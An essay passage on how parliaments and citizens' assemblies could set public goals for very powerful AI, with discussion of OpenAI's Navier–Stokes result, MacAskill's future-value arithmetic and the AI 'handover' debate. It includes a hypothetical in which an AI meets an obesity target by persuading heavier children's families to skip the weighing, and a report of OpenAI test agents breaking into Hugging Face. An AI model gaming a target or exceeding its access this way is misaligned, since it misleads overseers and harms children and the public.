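At the end of the Belgian panel, an official guaranteed that the citizens' work would reach politicians, but this did not commit the politicians to do anything with it. A parliament could make the public's choice much harder to ignore by deciding, before the first meeting, what would follow from that choice.

A government could start by setting aside the money. If £60 million is reserved for the winning goal, members have to choose between programmes of that size, and a minister who wants to drop the winner has to say where the money will go instead. Officials would need to work out what each option costs. They would also influence the result by deciding which goals to list, so members should be able to add their own, as the participants in Cambridge and Liverpool could.

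The programme also needs the kind of owner that Diamond and Luthra found Starmer's missions lacked. For childhood obesity, that would be a minister with authority over at least health and education. Naming the minister in advance gives the assembly someone to question about what the government can realistically do.

Ministers may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, but they should have to give those reasons. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, politicians have to respond to the recommendations of its assemblies and explain why they reject any of them. In 2004, the government of the Canadian province of British Columbia went further and promised a referendum if a citizens' assembly recommended a new voting system. The assembly recommended one, and 57.7 percent of voters supported it in 2005, just short of the 60 percent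 the government had required. Petit and Oleart note that it is still rare for assemblies to be linked to a binding decision in this way.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens' assemblies expect everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. Her objection is a good reason to leave the final vote to parliament or to the public as a whole, but it doesn't excuse ministers from answering the assembly. A later parliament could still cancel the programme, but it would have to do so openly.

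Parliament should also set a review date and a measure of success that officials can't change before then. For the obesity goal, an independent statistics office could compare areas that had the programme for four years with similar areas that didn't. The assembly should record its second choice, so that ministers who end a failed programme already know which goal the public wanted to try next.

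## Does very powerful AI change the answer?

A four-year review suits a programme for children's health, but the most capable AI systems can now finish some very hard work in days. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

### Who chose the problem?

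The Navier–Stokes equations describe how air, water and blood flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

Two private organisations selected the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Six were still open, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI then picked from that list, as it recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Its staff heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two of the problems. They had begun training a new model four days earlier, and decided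 to try it on all the open prize problems and a few others. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other prize problems.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the pair's method after learning of their progress, and that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the rumours about the proof's origins. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour about the pair inspired its effort.

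What the agents worked on therefore depended on fame, rivalry and the chance of success. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a test of a new model, but would be poor grounds for choosing which disease to study.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models write) while working on Navier–Stokes. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that output would cost $6.5 million, roughly a tenth as much as the largest project in the Genesis Mission. A government could easily afford that, but none could have bought the output because OpenAI had not released the model.

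Suppose a science ministry got the use of 10,000 such agents for 88 hours, perhaps as a condition of a large public contract. It would need a precise question and a way to check the answer. Mathematics has both. The official Navier–Stokes problem, for example, comes in four versions, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents. Childhood obesity comes with no such question or check, so officials would probably be tempted to choose another problem with a quick, checkable answer, much as OpenAI did.

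They could resist by looking for questions within a social problem whose answers can be checked. For example, the agents might search existing medicines for ones likely to act on a protein involved in a childhood cancer. Laboratories would still have to test any they found.

### A few companies and choices that last

An unreleased model has no customers, so its owner alone decides what it works on. One argument for leaving AI's uses to markets, that customers help to decide what companies build, therefore doesn't apply to such a model. The gap between what its owner can do and what everyone else can do may grow as the models improve.

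Companies are also taking up questions that used to belong to politics. In August 2026, OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team started a blog. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball, who heads the team, says its overarching question is how "free society" should "be restructured" to preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026). He is free to ask this, and he says the blog's contributors speak for themselves. But Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observes that people discuss building and aligning AI in concrete detail and say little about preparing society for it. If governments don't work on the question, the companies' answers may be the only detailed ones.

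The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to hurry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he argues that people alive today may make choices whose effects last for an extremely long time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists a global concentration of power and AI-enforced institutions among the possible causes of such lasting effects. Laws usually weaken as the officials who believe in them retire and their successors lose interest. An AI system that enforced a constitution would not be replaced in this way, so a mistake in the constitution could remain in force after everyone who made it had died.

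MacAskill isn't confident that such events will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that narrowing the range of possible futures need not make the future better or worse on average. If a country has to adopt one of two constitutions and nobody can tell which is better, choosing one narrows the country's future without improving it on average. I think this objection succeeds against locking in a favourite plan early. It does less damage to the case for public involvement, because public debate might help people work out which constitution is better.

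Most of the goals that governments might set for AI can be changed later. Lock-in is a reason to decide early who may command the most powerful systems, but it gives a health ministry little reason to rush to set its goals.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill also disputes the idea that safety should come first because everything else can wait. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he separates surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (how good the future is if people survive). He scores each future as a percentage of the best one people could feasibly reach.

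His illustrative figures are an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best possible one, for an expected value of 8 percent. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making surviving futures as good as possible would instead raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

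| Chance of survival | Value of the future if people survive | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from a perfect future | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 80% | 70% | 14 points | 24 points | 1.7 |
| 50% | 70% | 35 points | 15 points | 0.4 |

The first two rows use MacAskill's figures, and the others apply the same arithmetic to different guesses. The result depends heavily on the second column. Someone who thinks a world without poverty or serious disease would be nearly as good as possible will set that figure high, in which case survival may matter more. MacAskill sets it low because he thinks a world that most people would call a utopia could still fall far short of the best one.

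The arithmetic also leaves out how hard each job is. MacAskill considers this the main weakness of his case, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he says that nobody has deeply vetted his practical suggestions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. Supporters of a safety-only policy make a similar point.

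Even if MacAskill is right, his argument doesn't settle whether a government should put health before housing. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing now to one vision would be "a great mistake". He would rather aim for viatopia, his term for a society well placed to find its way to a good future. In such a society, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A government with this aim would try to keep power dispersed, but it wouldn't adopt a detailed plan for society in 2100.

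### Elections and 88 hours

A five-year parliamentary term is about 500 times as long as the agents spent on Navier–Stokes. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks superhuman AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if current trends continue. A government could barely convene an assembly and pass a budget in a year.

Emergencies make planning even harder. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects a new urgent problem every month, such as the software vulnerabilities that AI systems discovered in October, and expects much of AI policy to come out of these emergencies. He had earlier told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", since people first form a demand and officials then respond. On that view, having no goals for AI in advance is not a serious failing. But a reactive approach fails if an event leaves the government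 unable to respond.

The public's wishes also change much more slowly than AI does. Parents who want healthy children this year will want them next year too, whatever models come out. A parliament could therefore rank its broad priorities once a year and let a small public board assign computing power from week to week, as OpenAI's staff did in September. The board would need some freedom, but enough freedom would make it the real decision-maker. If it published each decision with the reasons, parliament could at least see that happening.

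### A health target met in the wrong way

A very capable system may also pursue a goal too literally. Suppose a government asks one to cut the share of children who leave primary school obese from 22 percent to 16.5 percent. The government gives it a budget and permission to write to families, but doesn't specify a method.

Of every 1,000 children, 220 are obese. Parents can withdraw a child from the school weighing, and the parents of heavier children worry most about it. The system writes to these parents, kindly and truthfully, about their right to withdraw. If 70 of the 220 obese children stay away, nurses weigh 930 children and find that 150 are obese, which makes the official rate 16.1 percent. The government beats its target without any child losing weight.

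In a year group of 600,000 children, this trick would mean persuading 42,000 families, each with a letter that answered its own worries. A lazy official could think of it but would struggle to carry it out, whereas an AI system could write the letters in an afternoon.

The government could close the loophole by counting every missing child as obese. The easiest way to meet the target might then be a harsh diet in the month before the weighing, which some children would follow until they became ill. Each correction rules out one bad method, and a more capable system is better at finding the others.

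More capable models may also be better at understanding what people meant. A well-designed one might tell the minister about the loophole, while a contractor who stood to gain from it might keep quiet. But a minister shouldn't count on this. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

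The usual advice to set the result and leave the method open is good when officials don't know the best method and suppliers have only a modest ability to exploit a flawed measure. With a very capable system, a government should restrict the methods too. It could require staff to approve any message to families, and have doctors check a random sample of children for eating disorders and fitness without telling the developer which checks they would use. These precautions would slow the programme and might block some good ideas, but a government can relax them as it learns.

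### A state with powerful AI

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and tax collectors can resign. MacAskill warns in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that superintelligence could remove this check, because a country's military and whole economy could in principle answer to a single person. Citizens would also lose bargaining power. If a government got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, a general strike would hardly reduce that revenue.

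A ruler could build up such power in the name of a popular goal. Computers that a government acquires to search for cancer drugs can also search private messages, and reprogramming them takes much less time than building them.

Governments already use purchasing to pressure AI companies. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, this was because the company would not let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to take its place. One company's refusal is weak protection if a rival will take the contract. Laws against such surveillance, if courts were willing to enforce them, would protect people whichever company supplied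 the model.

The danger depends more on what the government controls than on the goal it sets. A health ministry can pay developers when children get healthier without controlling anyone's model. If the ministry owns the country's most powerful model, it has that control even if its first project is harmless.

### Few goals, short terms and several bodies

Supporters of public goals can answer these objections by proposing that a government set only a few goals, give each a sunset clause, and divide the means of pursuing them among several bodies. This fits MacAskill's wish to keep options open. Journalists and opposition parties could examine how officials measure each of three goals, but could hardly do so for 33. The sunset clauses would matter most for decisions about who controls AI.

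Dividing control of powerful AI makes it more likely that at least one body will misuse it, a drawback that supporters seldom discuss. Suppose any public body that controls powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of misusing it. If one body controls everything, the chance that all of it is misused is 20 percent. If three independent bodies each control a third, the chance that all three misuse their share falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one does rises to 49 percent.

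That tradeoff is worthwhile when the main fear is a government that nobody can remove, because two honest bodies can resist a third. But when a single failure could be disastrous, as with a model that can design a dangerous virus, access should stay with very few people, under close inspection. The calculation also assumes that the bodies fail independently. If all three rent the same model from the same company, a fault in that model could mislead all three at once.

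### Should AI choose the goals?

People might also ask AI to choose the goals, and AI leaders debated a similar idea in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. They reason from cases such as self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show a machine is safer than a person, insisting on the person leads to more deaths.

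Mills connected this view with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

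Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting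 humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The denial and the remarks are mostly compatible, since driving a car is life-critical but isn't governing. His imagined economy is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding what society should reward is highly political. But he described that economy as only one possibility, and suggested that the AI systems' choices could derive from human values.

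His distinction is clear at the extremes. Designing a drug is a task, and deciding whether sick children should come before homeless veterans is governing. But a health minister might ask an AI system each year how to divide £90 million and accept every answer because it has a better record than the department. The minister would still sign the budget, but the system would be setting the priorities. A government could guard against this by asking the system for several budgets, with the likely winners and losers under each, and leaving the choice to elected officials.

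Ball, who rejects what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably run companies and governments, thinks its adherents overestimate how fast AI displaces people. He points out that anyone who had foreseen today's models five or ten years ago would probably have expected far more unemployment by now. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the leaders of all the AI companies reject a handover to AI but have no better plan and talk vaguely about "doing something democratic". The only plan he considers sound is not to build superintelligent AI. Someone who agrees with him should give a ban or a treaty much higher priority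 than any mission for health.

### How much time is there?

Much of the urgency in these arguments comes from assuming that society will change as fast as AI improves. The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

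Kapoor and colleagues describe two opposing mistakes. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but would then ask how to make testing faster, for instance by simulating parts of it on computers.

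They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Navier–Stokes has an easily checked answer, so the 88 hours are a poor guide to how soon AI could reduce childhood obesity.

If even very powerful AI is adopted slowly, governments have time to choose most social goals through ordinary politics. Persuading teachers, cooks and parents to accept a tool for schools, for example, takes years however capable the model is. Governments would also do better to set goals for removing whatever is slowing progress. Since AI companies will probably work on drug discovery anyway, a government might set a goal for how quickly hospitals can recruit patients for trials.

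Their argument is weaker where AI doesn't need anyone's cooperation. In October 2026, for example, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. AI companies can also reorganise themselves much faster than a health service can. By September, Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code. The most capable models could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and schools changed slowly. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September several AI executives backed proposals to slow AI development. Those proposals would narrow the gap. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

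Legislators should therefore decide soon who may direct the most capable models, what governments may never use them for and who can inspect them, because those rules will be hardest to write once someone already holds that power. They can leave the choice of whether AI should focus on health, housing or climate to the next election or assembly, and revise it at the one after.
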